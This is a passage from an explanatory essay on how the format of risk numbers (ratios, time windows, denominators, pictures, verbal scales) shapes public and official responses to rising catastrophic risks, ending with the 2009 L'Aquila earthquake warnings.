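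The warning would have prevented about 140 clots for every million women who switched from a third-generation pill to an older one. This benefit seems to have been real, since pill users had fewer clots after the scare than they would have had if their choice of pill had not changed, according to Hollander's *Most Refined Analysis to Date Confirms Link Between Third-Generation Pills and Venous Thromboembolism*. But women who gave up contraception and became pregnant faced about twice the clot risk of a third-generation pill, according to The Independent's *Health*. Switching pills was close to a proportionate response, and the women who stopped altogether bore most of the harm.

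Experts still disagreed years later about whether "doubled" was correct. Del Bono and colleagues write that later evidence disproved it, while the analysis Hollander describes confirmed a higher risk. The pill scare is also weak evidence about wording, because every woman heard the same warning and there was no comparison group who heard only "2 in 7,000 instead of 1 in 7,000". An emergency announcement with massive press coverage might have frightened people however the risk was expressed.

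### When readers have both probabilities

A ratio still has some effect on people when they also see both numbers. Benda and colleagues report a strong study in which people thought a treatment more effective when they saw the relative reduction as well as the two percentages, even though they could have calculated it from those percentages. Also, in some of the 17 comparisons of intentions, people saw the relative reduction together with other figures. So a missing baseline cannot fully explain the effect, although few studies have isolated what a stated ratio adds.

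The wording of the absolute increase matters too. People worried less about a drug's side effect when they read that it affected 10 in 100 people without the drug and 3 more in 100 with it than when they read that it affected 10 in 100 without the drug and 13 in 100 with it. *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes*, a guide for people who design decision aids for patients, suggests that the "3 more" wording draws attention to how small the change is compared with the total.

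Giving readers the baseline and the ratio, and leaving them to work out the new probability, is a poor compromise. In the 1993 experiment, only 28% of people given the baseline and the relative change correctly identified the absolute benefit. *Randomized trial of dentists’ understanding* describes similar confusion among dentists, who read that 4% of untreated patients with gum disease would lose several teeth, and that treatment would prevent 25% of those cases, or 50% with antibiotics. The correct benefits are 1 and 2 patients in every 100, but many dentists answered 25 and 50. "The risk was 0.3% and is now five times higher" is therefore harder for readers to understand than "the risk has risen from 0.3% to 1.5%".

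Welsh, Steacy and colleagues (2016), in *A Tale of Two Disasters*, gave people both probabilities without stating the ratio. They asked 294 residents of Adelaide, Australia, to imagine inheriting a $400,000 house in the nearby hills. In the scenario, scientists had just raised their estimate of the chance that a disaster would destroy the house to 1% a year for the next ten years. The earlier estimate was 0.1% for some people and 0.01% for others, so it had risen either tenfold or a hundredfold. The disaster was either a bushfire or an earthquake, and the probabilities appeared either as percentages or in the 1-in-X format.

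Everyone chose from the same four options. At 1% a year, the chance of losing $400,000 within ten years is 9.56%, an expected loss of about $38,000. The first preparation package would halve the risk, and the second would cut it by three quarters.

| Option | Cost now | Expected loss over ten years | Total | Share choosing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | $0 | $40,000 | $40,000 | 20% |
| Basic preparation | $10,000 | $20,000 | $30,000 | 42% |
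| Fuller preparation | $20,000 | $10,000 | $30,000 | 20% |
| Sell the house at a loss | $40,000 | $0 | $40,000 | 18% |

On average, doing nothing and selling cost the same, and either kind of preparation costs about $10,000 less. A cautious owner might still reasonably sell, because losing a whole house can hurt far more than its price suggests. Doing nothing was the right choice at the old estimates, because basic preparation would have cost $10,000 and saved only about $2,000 over ten years at a yearly risk of 0.1%, or about $200 at 0.01%. Once the risk is 1%, the earlier figure should not affect the owner's decision.

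The size of the rise made no detectable difference to people's choices, which is what the cost rule recommends. But the experiment can't establish that people given both numbers ignore a misleading ratio. The absolute increase was 0.99 points in one case and 0.9 in the other, so people who responded only to absolute increases would have chosen much the same way in both. So would people who ignored the numbers, because the new probability was always 1%.

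The sample was also small. Welsh and colleagues acknowledge that they had slightly too few people for the full design, and they give no statistics for the effect they didn't find. About 147 people saw each size of rise, so the study had a good chance of detecting only a large effect, a shift of roughly 13 percentage points in the share who did nothing. A hundredfold rise could have shifted that share by half as much without the study detecting it.

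The format of the numbers did have an effect. Among people who saw percentages, 26% did nothing and 13% sold the house. Among those who saw "1 in 100", 14% did nothing and 23% sold. The share who chose either kind of preparation hardly differed, at 61% and 64%. The 1-in-X format made people less likely to dismiss the risk, but most of the shift was toward selling, the most extreme response. Ancker, Benda and colleagues found in *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2* that the 1-in-X format changes how people perceive a probability, and concluded that the evidence for using numbers to change perceptions is much stronger than the evidence for using them to change behaviour.

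Among people who saw a percentage for an earthquake, 41% did nothing, compared with about 13% in each of the other three groups. The 41% comes from only about 74 people, but a gap this wide is unlikely to be due to chance. Adelaide has had no damaging earthquake since the 1950s but has bushfires every year. In the bushfire group, 59% of people had suffered injury or property loss from a fire, or had friends, family or neighbours who had. Only 14% of the earthquake group had a similar connection to an earthquake. People with this kind of experience were more likely to choose preparation, while the number of past disasters people could remember made no difference. Forecasts of catastrophe are also usually percentages for events that few people have any experience of.

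### Should a report include the ratio?

Reporters could print both probabilities, and the BBC experiment suggests that readers would not find the story any duller. They would still have to decide whether to add a ratio such as "five times more likely", because the medical evidence suggests that ratios can mislead people even when the baseline is given.

Farmer and colleagues suggest that giving the relative risk may be appropriate when a risk is small, its consequences are severe and the precaution is easy, as with wearing a seatbelt. The cost rule supports this when a precaution cuts a risk by a fixed fraction. The case for giving the ratio is weaker when the response is expensive or drastic. Someone might stop taking the pill over an extra 1-in-7,000 risk if given the ratio, but not if given only the two probabilities.

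None of these studies tested a rising risk of catastrophe. The medical research mostly concerns reductions in risk, often from baselines of several percent, and Farmer and colleagues caution that people may respond differently to increases and to very small risks. A better experiment would give every participant both probabilities, tell only half of the participants the ratio, and vary both the baseline and the new probability. That would show whether people respond to the new probability, the absolute increase or the ratio.

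Printing the baseline also assumes that there is an agreed one. Benda and colleagues found no studies on how to present uncertainty about a difference between two probabilities. The forecasters in the later epidemic survey gave such different estimates that they could have agreed that a new technology had doubled the risk while disagreeing completely about the risk before and after. Heard and Rakow defend relative risks in a similar situation, when the absolute risk varies so much from person to person that no single figure is right for everyone.

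## Which ways of presenting a number make reactions follow its size?

Ratios such as "doubled" and pictures that show only the victims tend to raise concern. The added concern helps if people were ignoring a serious risk, but does harm if they were already overreacting to a trivial one. A format that leads to proportionate responses has to make people worry more about larger risks and less about smaller ones.

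Economists use a scope test to check whether the amount people will pay for a risk reduction changes with its size. In an internal scope test, each person values several sizes of reduction, while in an external test, different people value different sizes. These definitions come from the Environmental Law Institute's workshop proceedings, *Valuing Health for Environmental Policy with Special Emphasis on Children's Health Issues* (1999). Under a stricter test, people should pay in proportion to the reduction, or about twice as much for twice the reduction, as long as the sums are small compared with their income.

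Reactions to plain numbers often fail even the looser test. Howard Kunreuther and colleagues found equal premiums across a hundredfold range of extremely small risks. According to Sunstein's *Probability Neglect* (2002), they also found nearly equal premiums for larger risks of 1 in 650, 1 in 6,300 and 1 in 68,000.

Seeing two sizes together does not always make people react in proportion to them. Sunstein cites a study in which people would pay only 20% more to cut their risk of serious injury by 12 in 100,000 than by 4 in 100,000, when proportion implies three times as much. Readers of a news story that gives both the old and new probabilities may likewise treat them as much the same.

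### Longer time windows

Stating a small probability over a longer period makes the number larger without changing the risk. The best-known experiment on this dates from 1978, when few American drivers wore seat belts. In *Accident Probabilities and Seat Belt Usage*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein estimated that 1 car trip in 3.5 million ended in a death and 1 in 100,000 in a disabling injury. Over 50 years of driving, or about 40,000 trips, the chances rise to about 1% for death and 33% for at least one disabling injury.

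In a study of seat belt use, 41 people saw risk figures for a single car trip and 38 others saw figures for a lifetime of driving. Most were students. In the single-trip group, 10% expected to change how often they wore a belt, while 39% of the lifetime group expected to wear one more often. Support for a law requiring seat belts or air bags was 54% in the single-trip group and 78% in the lifetime group.

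The effect can't be attributed to the numbers alone, because each group also read an argument. The single-trip figures came with a statement that wearing a belt was "just not necessary", and the lifetime figures with one that it was "quite important". The study also measured only what people expected to do. Because both groups faced the same risk, the study shows that the longer window (or the argument) raised concern, but not whether it made concern follow the size of the risk.

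The cost rule gives the same answer over any period, provided the cost and the probability cover the same period. Suppose buckling up takes five seconds, belts prevent half of deaths, and each death shortens a life by 40 years. On one trip, those five seconds save about 180 seconds of expected life. Over 40,000 trips both figures are 40,000 times larger, so the time saved is still 36 times the time spent. The lifetime figures moved people toward the right answer, but they might equally have persuaded people to take a precaution that wasn't worthwhile.

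*Broad Bracketing for Low Probability Events* (Chaudhry, Hand and Kunreuther, 2020) left out the arguments and used real money, though only about one participant in a hundred could win the large payout. In the first experiment, 1,076 people started each of 15 rounds with $95 and chose between losing 45 cents for certain and taking a 1% chance of losing $45. Some were told that the chance of a loss was 1% per round, and others that the chance of at least one loss in 30 rounds was 26%. In the first round, about 58% of those who saw the 1% figure chose the certain loss, compared with 70% of those who saw 26%.

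The researchers repeated the experiment as a choice about flood insurance, and showing the risk over a longer period increased purchases by 15 percentage points. In most versions the effect lasted through all 15 rounds, even though participants learned after each one whether a flood had happened. The effect was smaller, about 6 points, among people living in flood-prone American counties, 72% of whom bought the insurance even when they saw only the yearly risk.

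The longer window seems to have raised worry without making people more discerning. In one version, some participants could buy insurance for 350 units of the experiment's currency, the expected loss, while others had to pay 1,000. The higher price reduced purchases by about 10 points, but the 30-year window still added about 13. Cautious people may reasonably pay more than the expected loss, so this isn't proof of alarm. But the window increased the appeal of the expensive policy as much as that of the fairly priced one.

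Another experiment kept the flood risk at 1% a year and varied only the period over which it was stated. In the first round, 56% of people bought insurance when they saw the yearly figure. Between 70% and 73% did when they saw the chance over 5, 10, 30 or 200 years, although that chance ranged from 5% to 87%. A fairly short period seems to be enough to get people to take the risk seriously, and a longer one adds little. Some people also seem to have misread the period as a deadline. Purchases dipped just after the fifth round among those who had seen the five-year figure, as if the danger had passed. Forecasts of a catastrophe "by 2030" could lead to the same mistake.

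The last experiment varied the risk itself, so it is the best test of sensitivity to size. Each of 2,303 people made one choice after reading that the chance of at least one flood over either 10 or 200 years was 1%, 10%, 26%, 63% or 87%. Each extra percentage point of probability raised purchases by about 0.4 points with the 10-year window, but by only 0.2 with the 200-year window.

People took the time window into account, but far too little. An 87% chance of a flood in 10 years implies a yearly risk of about 18%, while the same chance over 200 years implies about 1%. Chaudhry and colleagues' fitted model predicts that roughly 80% of people would insure against the 10-year risk and roughly 60% against the 200-year risk. When the stated probability was below 50%, purchases were much the same for both windows, although the yearly risk was around 20 times higher for the shorter one.

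A 10-year window seems to suit risks such as the epidemic in the 2025 forecast, whose two estimates become 3% and 14% over a decade. In the flood experiment, purchases rose from under 40% to over 55% as the 10-year probability went from 1% to 10%, so people seem to respond to differences in that range. For rarer events, Chaudhry and colleagues suggest that communicators might present a 0.1% yearly risk as an 18% chance over 200 years, but their own results count against this. If people react to 18% over 200 years much as they would to 18% over 10, they are treating the risk as about 20 times larger than it is, and could go from dismissing it to being alarmed by it.

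Communicators can also give both the yearly and the 30-year figure. In the flood-prone counties, purchases over the 15 rounds averaged 65% with the yearly figure, 68% with both and 70% with the 30-year figure alone. These differences are small, and nobody varied the risk to test whether showing both figures makes people more sensitive to its size.

### Large numerators and missing denominators

The time window is a kind of denominator, and people often neglect denominators. One form of this neglect is ratio bias, the tendency to judge an event as more likely when its probability appears as a ratio of larger numbers, such as 20 in 100 instead of 2 in 10. Bonner and Newell (2008), in *How to make a risk seem riskier*, describe the best-known example, a 1997 study by Kimihiko Yamagishi. Participants rated cancer as riskier when they read that it killed 1,286 out of 10,000 people (12.86%) than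 when they read that it killed 24.14 out of 100.

A likely explanation is that people start from the number of deaths and adjust too little for the size of the group. The same habit can affect treatment choices. In another study that Bonner and Newell describe, people would accept a treatment with up to a 37.1% chance of death when shown deaths per 100 patients, but only up to 17.6% when shown deaths per 1,000.

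Bonner and Newell tested whether people neglect time in the same way. In two sessions about a week apart, 48 students rated 11 causes of death on a scale from 0 to 25, once using deaths per day and once using the equivalent deaths per year. The order varied between students. The average rating was 13.2 for the daily figures and 14.5 for the yearly ones, a modest effect. Thirty students gave higher average ratings to the yearly figures and 18 to the daily ones. An earlier study had found that "every day" sounded more dangerous than "every year", but it had described the deaths only as "a significant number", without giving a figure.

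Ratio bias is a particular problem when a probability changes. Someone who reads that the yearly risk of an epidemic has gone from 30 in 10,000 to 1.5 in 100 might think it had fallen, when it has risen fivefold. Giving both figures with the same denominator and time window, as 3 in 1,000 and 15 in 1,000 a year, removes this confusion. The choice of denominator still matters, because the medical study suggests that "15 in 1,000" will worry people more than "1.5 in 100".

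People can be less willing to pay to reduce a small risk when a picture shows everyone at risk instead of only those harmed. Stone and colleagues found that pie charts of everyone at risk lowered what people would pay for a safer toothpaste, then ran a second experiment with 414 students. The ordinary toothpaste cost $2.29. Students offered an average of $3.94 for the safer one when bars showed only the users who would get gum disease (30 with the ordinary toothpaste and 15 with the safer one), $3.23 when they saw just the numbers, and $3.12 when the bars also showed all 5,000 users. Each bar had its number printed on it, so misreading the picture can't explain the difference.

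A picture of 30 victims looks the same whether 65 or 4,000 people were at risk, so it can't help anyone tell a common harm from a rare one. An earlier study of running shoes by Stone and a colleague fits this. Picturing the victims raised what people would pay to halve a risk of 30 in 4,000, but made no difference for a risk of 30 in 65, where so few people were at risk that hiding the total didn't matter. Showing everyone at risk removes the exaggeration for rare harms, but the toothpaste experiments tested only one size of risk, so we don't know whether it makes concern proportionate. For a catastrophe, a faithful picture of a tiny probability could also make the risk easier to dismiss.

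### Comparisons and scales

Most people have little sense of what 1 in 100,000 means, so communicators often compare it with a familiar danger. In *Making Low Probabilities Useful*, Kunreuther, Novemsky and Kahneman (2001) tested whether people could tell safer chemical plants from more dangerous ones when the risk of a serious accident was compared with other risks, such as death in a car crash. They concluded that people need "fairly rich context information" to do so, particularly comparisons at points along the probability scale, which give them a feeling for what the numbers mean.

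The choice of comparison matters a great deal for a catastrophe. If an epidemic with 100,000 deaths worldwide has a 1.5% chance of happening in a year, an average person's chance of dying in it is about 2 in 10 million. In a survey about air bags, Corso, Hammitt and Graham used the same figure for the yearly chance of being killed by lightning. The comparison is accurate for one person's risk of death, but it encourages people to dismiss the epidemic, because lightning doesn't kill 100,000 people at once. Comparing the epidemic to a flood that has a 1% chance of happening each year would make it sound like something to insure against. A fair presentation would need comparisons for both the individual's risk of death and the chance that the epidemic happens.

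The air-bag survey came closest to finding formats that pass the strict test. In *Valuing Mortality-Risk Reduction*, Corso, Hammitt and Graham (2001) asked Americans what they would pay for a side-impact air bag that lowered their yearly risk of dying in a car crash to 1.5 in 10,000. The starting risk was 2.5 in 10,000 for some people and 2 in 10,000 for others, so the air bag removed twice as much risk for the first group.

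An early version of the study, in the Environmental Law Institute proceedings, describes the design. The researchers recruited people by telephone, mailed them materials and then called back to interview them. They had completed 1,104 interviews by March 1999. One group saw no visual aid. Two others saw the risks on a ladder, either linear or logarithmic, where equal steps multiply the risk by equal amounts. Both ladders included comparisons such as dying in a fire, and showed how many people a risk would affect, such as one person in every small town for 1 in 10,000. The last group received a large sheet with 25,000 dots, on which the bigger reduction equals 2.5 dots and the smaller equals 1.25.

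People with no visual aid didn't offer reliably more money for the larger reduction. People with any of the three aids did, but their offers were consistent with proportionality only if they had seen the logarithmic ladder or the dots, not the linear ladder. This is odd, because the larger reduction is exactly twice as long as the smaller on an ordinary linear scale but only 1.8 times as long on a logarithmic one. The linear ladder was unusual, though, with sections that shrank as the risks got smaller.

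"Consistent with proportion" is also weaker than it sounds. The larger reduction was twice the smaller in absolute terms, but only 1.6 times the smaller as a share of the starting risk (40% versus 25%). The early version had roughly 140 people in each of its eight combinations of aid and starting risk. With groups of that size, it would be hard to tell whether people paid in proportion to the absolute reduction or the relative one.

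Some aids don't help. In an earlier experiment by Hammitt and Graham, described in the proceedings, expressing probabilities as minutes in a year (so that 20 in 100,000 became 105 minutes) did not make people's payments more sensitive to the size of the risk reduction. Minutes in a year may be no easier to judge than the original probability, whereas a ladder shows how a risk compares with others that people already know.

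None of these experiments concerned a global catastrophe or a probability that changed over time, so applying their results to a rising risk of catastrophe takes some guesswork, especially about how alarmed people would be. The table includes the 1-in-X format that Welsh and colleagues tested on homeowners.

| Format | Dismissal | Alarm | Sensitivity to size |
|---|---|---|---|
| One small probability, no context | Common | Some people still pay far too much | Very weak, even across a hundredfold range |
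| 10-year window instead of one year | Falls | May rise, since people also buy more overpriced insurance | Fairly good when all the risks cover 10 years |
| 200-year window | Falls | Likely for very rare events | About half as strong as with 10 years |
| Short and long windows together | Falls slightly | Probably lower than with the long window alone | Untested |
| 1 in 100 instead of 1% | Falls | Rises, with more people selling the house | Untested |
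| Larger denominator, such as 1,286 in 10,000 | Falls | Rises | Can reverse the order of two risks if their denominators differ |
| Picture of victims only | Falls for rare harms | Can rise for rare harms | Poor, because the picture leaves out how many were at risk |
| Picture of victims and everyone at risk | May rise | Falls | Untested |
| Several comparisons along a probability scale | Depends on the comparisons | Depends on the comparisons | Better than with a number alone |
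| Linear risk ladder | Not measured | Not measured | Payments rise with size, but out of proportion |
| Logarithmic risk ladder or 25,000 dots | Not measured | Not measured | Payments consistent with proportion |

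## Do officials and experts respond differently from the public?

Where researchers have compared officials with the public, officials have mostly made the same mistakes. They might have done better, because they have training, staff and professional reasons to get probabilities right, or worse, because they spend other people's money and answer to voters. Most of the experiments so far involved students, homeowners or newspaper readers, although ministers, generals and their advisers make most of the decisions about catastrophes.

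### Percentages in a security briefing

Many intelligence officials dislike putting numbers on their judgments, partly because they fear that a percentage looks more scientific than it is and could make leaders too bold. *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) tested this concern on 407 officials at two American military colleges, most of them officers around the rank of colonel. The officials read about operations such as a raid to free hostages in Syria and rated their support on a seven-point scale. In one version of the raid, some read that the hostages were "likely" to be at the site, while others read that there was a 65% chance.

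People were more cautious when given numbers instead of words. Among 199 officials at one college, average support for that version of the raid was 4.52 with numbers, compared with 5.33 with words, and support for waiting for more information rose from 3.14 to 4.11. Numbers cut support for the same version by 0.92 at the other college and by 0.98 among members of the public online, so officials and the public reacted almost identically. The effect was smaller for the other operations, and officials at the second college showed no reliable change across all of them.

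Friedman and colleagues could not tell whether people were weighing the risks more carefully or distrusted numbers. One possible explanation is that the numbers let people calculate the raid's overall chance of success. The raid would work only if the hostages were there (65%) and the soldiers could get them out alive (80%), which gives a 52% chance. People told only "likely" and "very likely" could not calculate this. The numbers may also have made the danger to civilians sound worse, because the chance of harming them was "unlikely" in one version and 35% in the other.

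The smallest probability in the scenario was 35%, so the experiment can't show how officials react to a risk of 1%. It is also unclear what extra caution would mean when the risk of catastrophe is rising. Rejecting a raid is cautious, but asking for more information about a growing danger may just delay the response.

### How well officials judge probabilities

Friedman and colleagues also asked people to estimate probabilities themselves, and the officials were substantially more accurate than the public. Using numbers instead of words made both groups less accurate, by 14% for officials and 11% for the public, because people who used numbers gave more extreme answers. Using numbers did not reliably reduce accuracy among people whose accuracy was above the median for their group.

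In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman (2025) collected a larger set of estimates from 1,894 officials from more than forty NATO members and partner countries, who judged the chances that statements about world affairs were true. Statements they gave a 90% chance were true 57% of the time, and statements they gave a 10% chance were true 32% of the time. When they were completely certain, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. About two-thirds of them would have scored better by answering 50% to every question. The 775 online respondents who took one of the same surveys were about as overconfident.

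Some officials first spent about two minutes reading that earlier groups had been overconfident. Their average error score was 0.274, compared with 0.291 for the other officials (lower is better). That is a good improvement for two minutes of reading, but answering 50% every time would have scored 0.250, better than either group.

These results don't mean that officials underrate catastrophes threefold, because many of the survey's unlikely-sounding statements were true, whereas almost all the disasters people can imagine fail to happen in any given year. The surveys also found an error in the other direction. Friedman asked some officials how likely it was that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and others how likely the reverse was. Across 280 such pairs, the two average answers added up to 110% instead of 100%. People seem to find it easier to imagine that a statement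 is true than that it is false, so an official who hears about one specific disaster may overestimate its probability.

### How policymakers change their minds

Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, surveyed 400 government officials, aid staff and researchers, mostly at World Bank and Inter-American Development Bank workshops and offices, to study how people revise their estimates when they see new evidence. Each person guessed how much a programme would raise school enrolment, saw invented results from two studies, and then guessed again. One of the two results was two percentage points better than the person's guess for some people, and two points worse for others.

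Vivalt and Coville found that people changed their estimates more in response to good news than to bad. In one analysis, people closed about 17 percentage points more of the gap between their first guess and the new results when the news was good. The difference was smaller, and could have been due to chance, once Vivalt and Coville excluded people who overshot the new results or moved away from them. People also paid too little attention to how precise the results were. Policymakers started out with higher hopes for the programmes than researchers did and were more certain of them, although they knew the research less well. Vivalt and Coville found no reliable difference in bias between the groups, but only about 80 of the 400 participants were policymakers, so they could have missed a moderate difference.

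If officials treat risks the same way, they will react too little when the probability of a catastrophe rises and too much when it falls. They will also give a poorly supported revision of the probability almost as much weight as a well-supported one. This is only a guess, because nobody in the study estimated a risk. But *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2020) found that mayors and other municipal officials in Brazil would pay to learn research findings and changed their beliefs after learning them.

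### Elected politicians

Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues (2017), in *Nonrepresentative Representatives*, gave the same tasks to members of parliament and ordinary citizens in Belgium, Canada and Israel. One was the "Asian disease" problem. In its classic form, some participants choose between saving 200 of 600 people for certain and taking a one-in-three chance of saving them all, while others see the same options described in terms of deaths. The results below come from the *Supporting Materials for “Non-Representative Representatives”*.

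| Task | Politicians | Citizens |
|---|---|---|
| Took the gamble when the problem described lives saved | 41% | 36% |
| Took the gamble when the problem described deaths | 80% | 71% |
| Voted to extend a loan programme that had lost money | 84% | 71% |
| Chose whichever economic plan was already in place | 67% | 64% |
| Average sum in two years preferred to $10 million in six months | $14.3 million | $14.6 million |

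Politicians and citizens both took the gamble more often when the outcomes were described as deaths instead of lives saved. The share taking it rose by 39 percentage points among the 154 politicians and 35 among the 1,557 citizens, but there were too few politicians to say which group was more susceptible. *Accountability, Framing Effects, and Risk-Seeking by Elected Representatives* (Sheffer and Loewen, 2018) also found that this kind of wording affected the choices of 440 local politicians in the United States.

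The gap between politicians and citizens was clearest on the loan programme, where politicians were more willing to vote for further funding. Sheffer and colleagues interpret this as spending more because of money already lost. But the scenario included a forecast that another $100 million would be repaid in full and recover the earlier losses. Anyone who believed the forecast had a good reason to vote yes, so the politicians may simply have trusted government forecasts more than citizens did.

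The last row is relevant to long-term precautions. A politician who needs $14.3 million in two years to give up $10 million in six months is discounting the future by about 27% a year. At that rate, preventing a loss ten years from now is worth about one-eleventh as much as preventing it today. Citizens were just as impatient, so on this evidence politicians who neglect distant disasters share their voters' preferences. However, the money was for a community centre, and people may think differently about preventing deaths.

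None of these experiments gave an official a small probability of catastrophe and then a higher one. The closest, Vivalt and Coville's, changed the evidence about a benefit. A direct test would tell some officials that a yearly risk had risen from 0.3% to 1.5%, tell others only the 1.5% figure, and ask both groups how much they would spend to reduce it.

### How "remote" hides an eightfold rise

Officials often receive probabilities as words. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees American intelligence agencies, lists the permitted terms in its *Analytic Standards* (2015). In one set, "remote" means 1–5%, "highly improbable" 5–20% and "improbable" 20–45%. The standards have no term for a risk below 1%, so an analyst who thinks the risk is 0.5% has no term lower than "remote".

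| Change in probability | Relative increase | Absolute increase | Term before | Term after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% to 4% | 8 | 3.5 points | Remote | Remote |
| 4% to 6% | 1.5 | 2 points | Remote | Highly improbable |
| 6% to 19% | 3.2 | 13 points | Highly improbable | Highly improbable |
| 19% to 21% | 1.1 | 2 points | Highly improbable | Improbable |

For an epidemic that would do $1 trillion of damage, a rise in the annual probability from 0.5% to 4% increases the expected loss from $5 billion a year to $40 billion, but a minister who reads only the verbal label for the probability will see no change. The label does change when the probability rises from 4% to 6%, a much smaller increase.

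The standards partly remedy this by requiring analysts to explain how a major judgment differs from earlier ones. An analyst could therefore write that the risk, though still remote, has risen eightfold. But analysts who think in terms of the scale may not notice the rise, and some have had reason to avoid numbers. A 2015 Defense Intelligence Agency memorandum said that the agency did not condone using percentages to express likelihood.

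In *Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick* (The Cipher Brief), a former analyst estimates that only a tiny share of the thousands of assessments they wrote and edited used the official scale. They propose replacing its seven bands with four. Four bands may suit judgments about elections or peace talks, but wider bands would probably hide even more of the changes in a small risk.

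Readers also interpret verbal probabilities in their own ways. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, the Joint Chiefs of Staff put the plan's chance of success at about 30%, but their report to President Kennedy called it "a fair chance". According to Friedman, Baker and colleagues, the general who wrote the report expected readers to take this to mean "not too good", but Kennedy found it encouraging.

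*Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) tested how 924 people interpreted the American scale. Their interpretations matched the official ranges 32% of the time when they saw only the words, and 66% of the time when the range followed each word in brackets, as in "very unlikely (05–20%)". *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes*, which reports a later experiment with 1,202 people, found a similar advantage on NATO's scale, both for ranges in brackets and for ranges without words.

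Better definitions help as well. In *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2017) based their scales on what people already took the probability words to mean, and readers understood these scales better than the official American and British ones. But neither remedy conveys a rise within a single band. The label is "Remote (1–5%)" both before and after the eightfold rise, even though 0.5% falls outside that range.

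Narrower bands at the bottom would reveal some of these rises. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* compares several official scales and shows that the European Food Safety Authority has separate terms for 95–99% and 99–100%. The Authority's scale is symmetrical, so a rise from 0.5% to 4% would change the term from "almost impossible" to "extremely unlikely". NATO's bottom band covers everything below 10%, so the same rise would not change the term. For small risks, printing the old and new percentages would be simpler.

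### Blame for acting and blame for waiting

Officials who understand a probability may still respond out of proportion to it, because they face blame that the public does not. Suppose a precaution would certainly prevent a catastrophe that otherwise has probability p. An official who skips the precaution faces blame b if the catastrophe happens. An official who takes it faces blame u for wasting money, because nobody can see whether the catastrophe would otherwise have happened. An official who cares only about blame will act when p × b is greater than u, which means when p is greater than u/b.

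Under the cost rule, an official should act when the probability p exceeds C/L, the cost of the precaution divided by the loss. An official whose own threshold, u/b, is higher than C/L waits too long (dismissal), and one whose threshold is lower acts on risks too small to justify the cost (alarm).

The cost rule favours a precaution that costs $1 billion a year and would prevent a $1 trillion loss whenever the yearly risk is above 0.1%. An official who expects 50 times as much blame for a preventable catastrophe as for a wasted precaution will not act until the risk passes 2%. That official would act if the risk rose from 0.5% to 4%, although the precaution was already worthwhile at 0.5%. If the catastrophe brings 5,000 times as much blame, the official will act at 0.02%, when the expected loss is only $200 million a year.

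Blame for a disaster probably stops growing long before the loss does, because an official can lose office only once. A catastrophe that kills ten million people might be little worse for a minister's career than one that kills 100,000. This pushes officials toward dismissing the largest catastrophes. A terrorist attack that kills 20 people could also end a career, which pushes them toward alarm about smaller disasters that get a lot of attention.

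How much blame officials face for an unnecessary precaution depends on who notices the burden. A security check that delays millions of travellers by a few minutes may provoke little organised opposition, so officials can easily adopt too many such checks. A rule that is expensive for a few large companies will meet strong resistance even when it is worthwhile. Officials can also be blamed for a visible programme against a disaster that never arrives, as they were after the American swine flu vaccinations of 1976.

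Voters may add to the pressure to wait. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra compared federal disaster spending with presidential election results in American counties. Voters rewarded the president's party for relief spending but not for preparedness spending. They estimated that each dollar spent on preparedness was worth about $15 in reduced future damage. If the credit for relief is r, the blame for a disaster falls from b to b − r, and the official acts only when p exceeds u/(b − r). In the example with 50 times the blame, credit that cancelled 30 of the 50 would raise the tipping point from 2% to 5%, so a rise in p from 0.5% to 4% would no longer prompt action.

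Time in office has a similar effect. A politician who faces an election in two years gets little protection from a precaution that takes six years to work. This applies equally to laboratory-safety laws and the AI legislation now before the US Congress.

Officials may also choose measures that reduce blame without reducing risk. If a visible but useless programme lets a minister say "we acted", it is politically worthwhile whenever p times the blame it would deflect is greater than u. A published estimate that the risk has risen makes such a programme more attractive, because it leaves a record that the minister was warned. Advisers also have a reason to be vague, since a forecast of "remote" is easier to defend after a disaster than a forecast of 0.5%.

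Sheffer and colleagues tested one of these pressures. In the loan experiment, they told some politicians that the election was a month away and that reporters were asking how they would vote. In that group, 81% supported the extension, compared with 86% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Mentioning an election also didn't reliably change how long politicians would wait for a larger sum. The elections were imaginary, and neither task involved preventing a disaster.

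## Do warnings work better when the response is fixed in advance?

Officials who fear blame for both acting and waiting can partly avoid this dilemma by setting a threshold for action before a crisis, which then applies no matter who is in office. Italy had no such threshold when small earthquakes shook the city of L'Aquila in 2009. Japan now has thresholds for earthquakes, astronomers have one for asteroids, and American nuclear regulators have used one since 1998. The comparison is rough because the hazards differ and a disaster followed only in L'Aquila. The other cases can show whether people heard, understood and acted sensibly on a warning, but not whether it saved lives.

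### L'Aquila without a rule

The tremors around L'Aquila, a city of about 70,000 people in central Italy, became more frequent in January 2009. Schools evacuated. Gioacchino Giuliani, a technician at a nearby physics laboratory, used measurements of radon gas to predict large earthquakes. The press reported his predictions widely, although at least two were false alarms. Government scientists replied that nobody could predict earthquakes, that swarms of small ones were common in the area, and that the probability of a much larger one remained small.

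These statements were correct but left out how much the probability had changed. *Lessons of L'Aquila for Operational Earthquake Forecasting* (Jordan, 2013) estimates that the tremors had raised the probability of a large earthquake to perhaps 100 times its long-term average. Thomas Jordan chaired the international commission that Italy appointed after the disaster, and its report, *Operational Earthquake Forecasting* (Jordan, Chen and colleagues, 2011), explains that such increases typically leave the probability below 1% a day. Anyone who raised an alarm in L'Aquila would have been more than 100 times as likely to be wrong as someone who did not.

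On 31 March the Civil Protection Department, Italy's emergency agency, brought its expert commission on major risks to L'Aquila. A wiretap later showed that the department's head, Guido Bertolaso, had told a local official beforehand that "we want to reassure the public". The experts concluded that small tremors were not a sure predictor of a strong earthquake, which Jordan calls correct but incomplete. But at a press conference before the meeting, the department's deputy head, Bernardo De Bernardinis, who was not a seismologist, had said that scientists saw "no danger" because the tremors were releasing energy, which was wrong.

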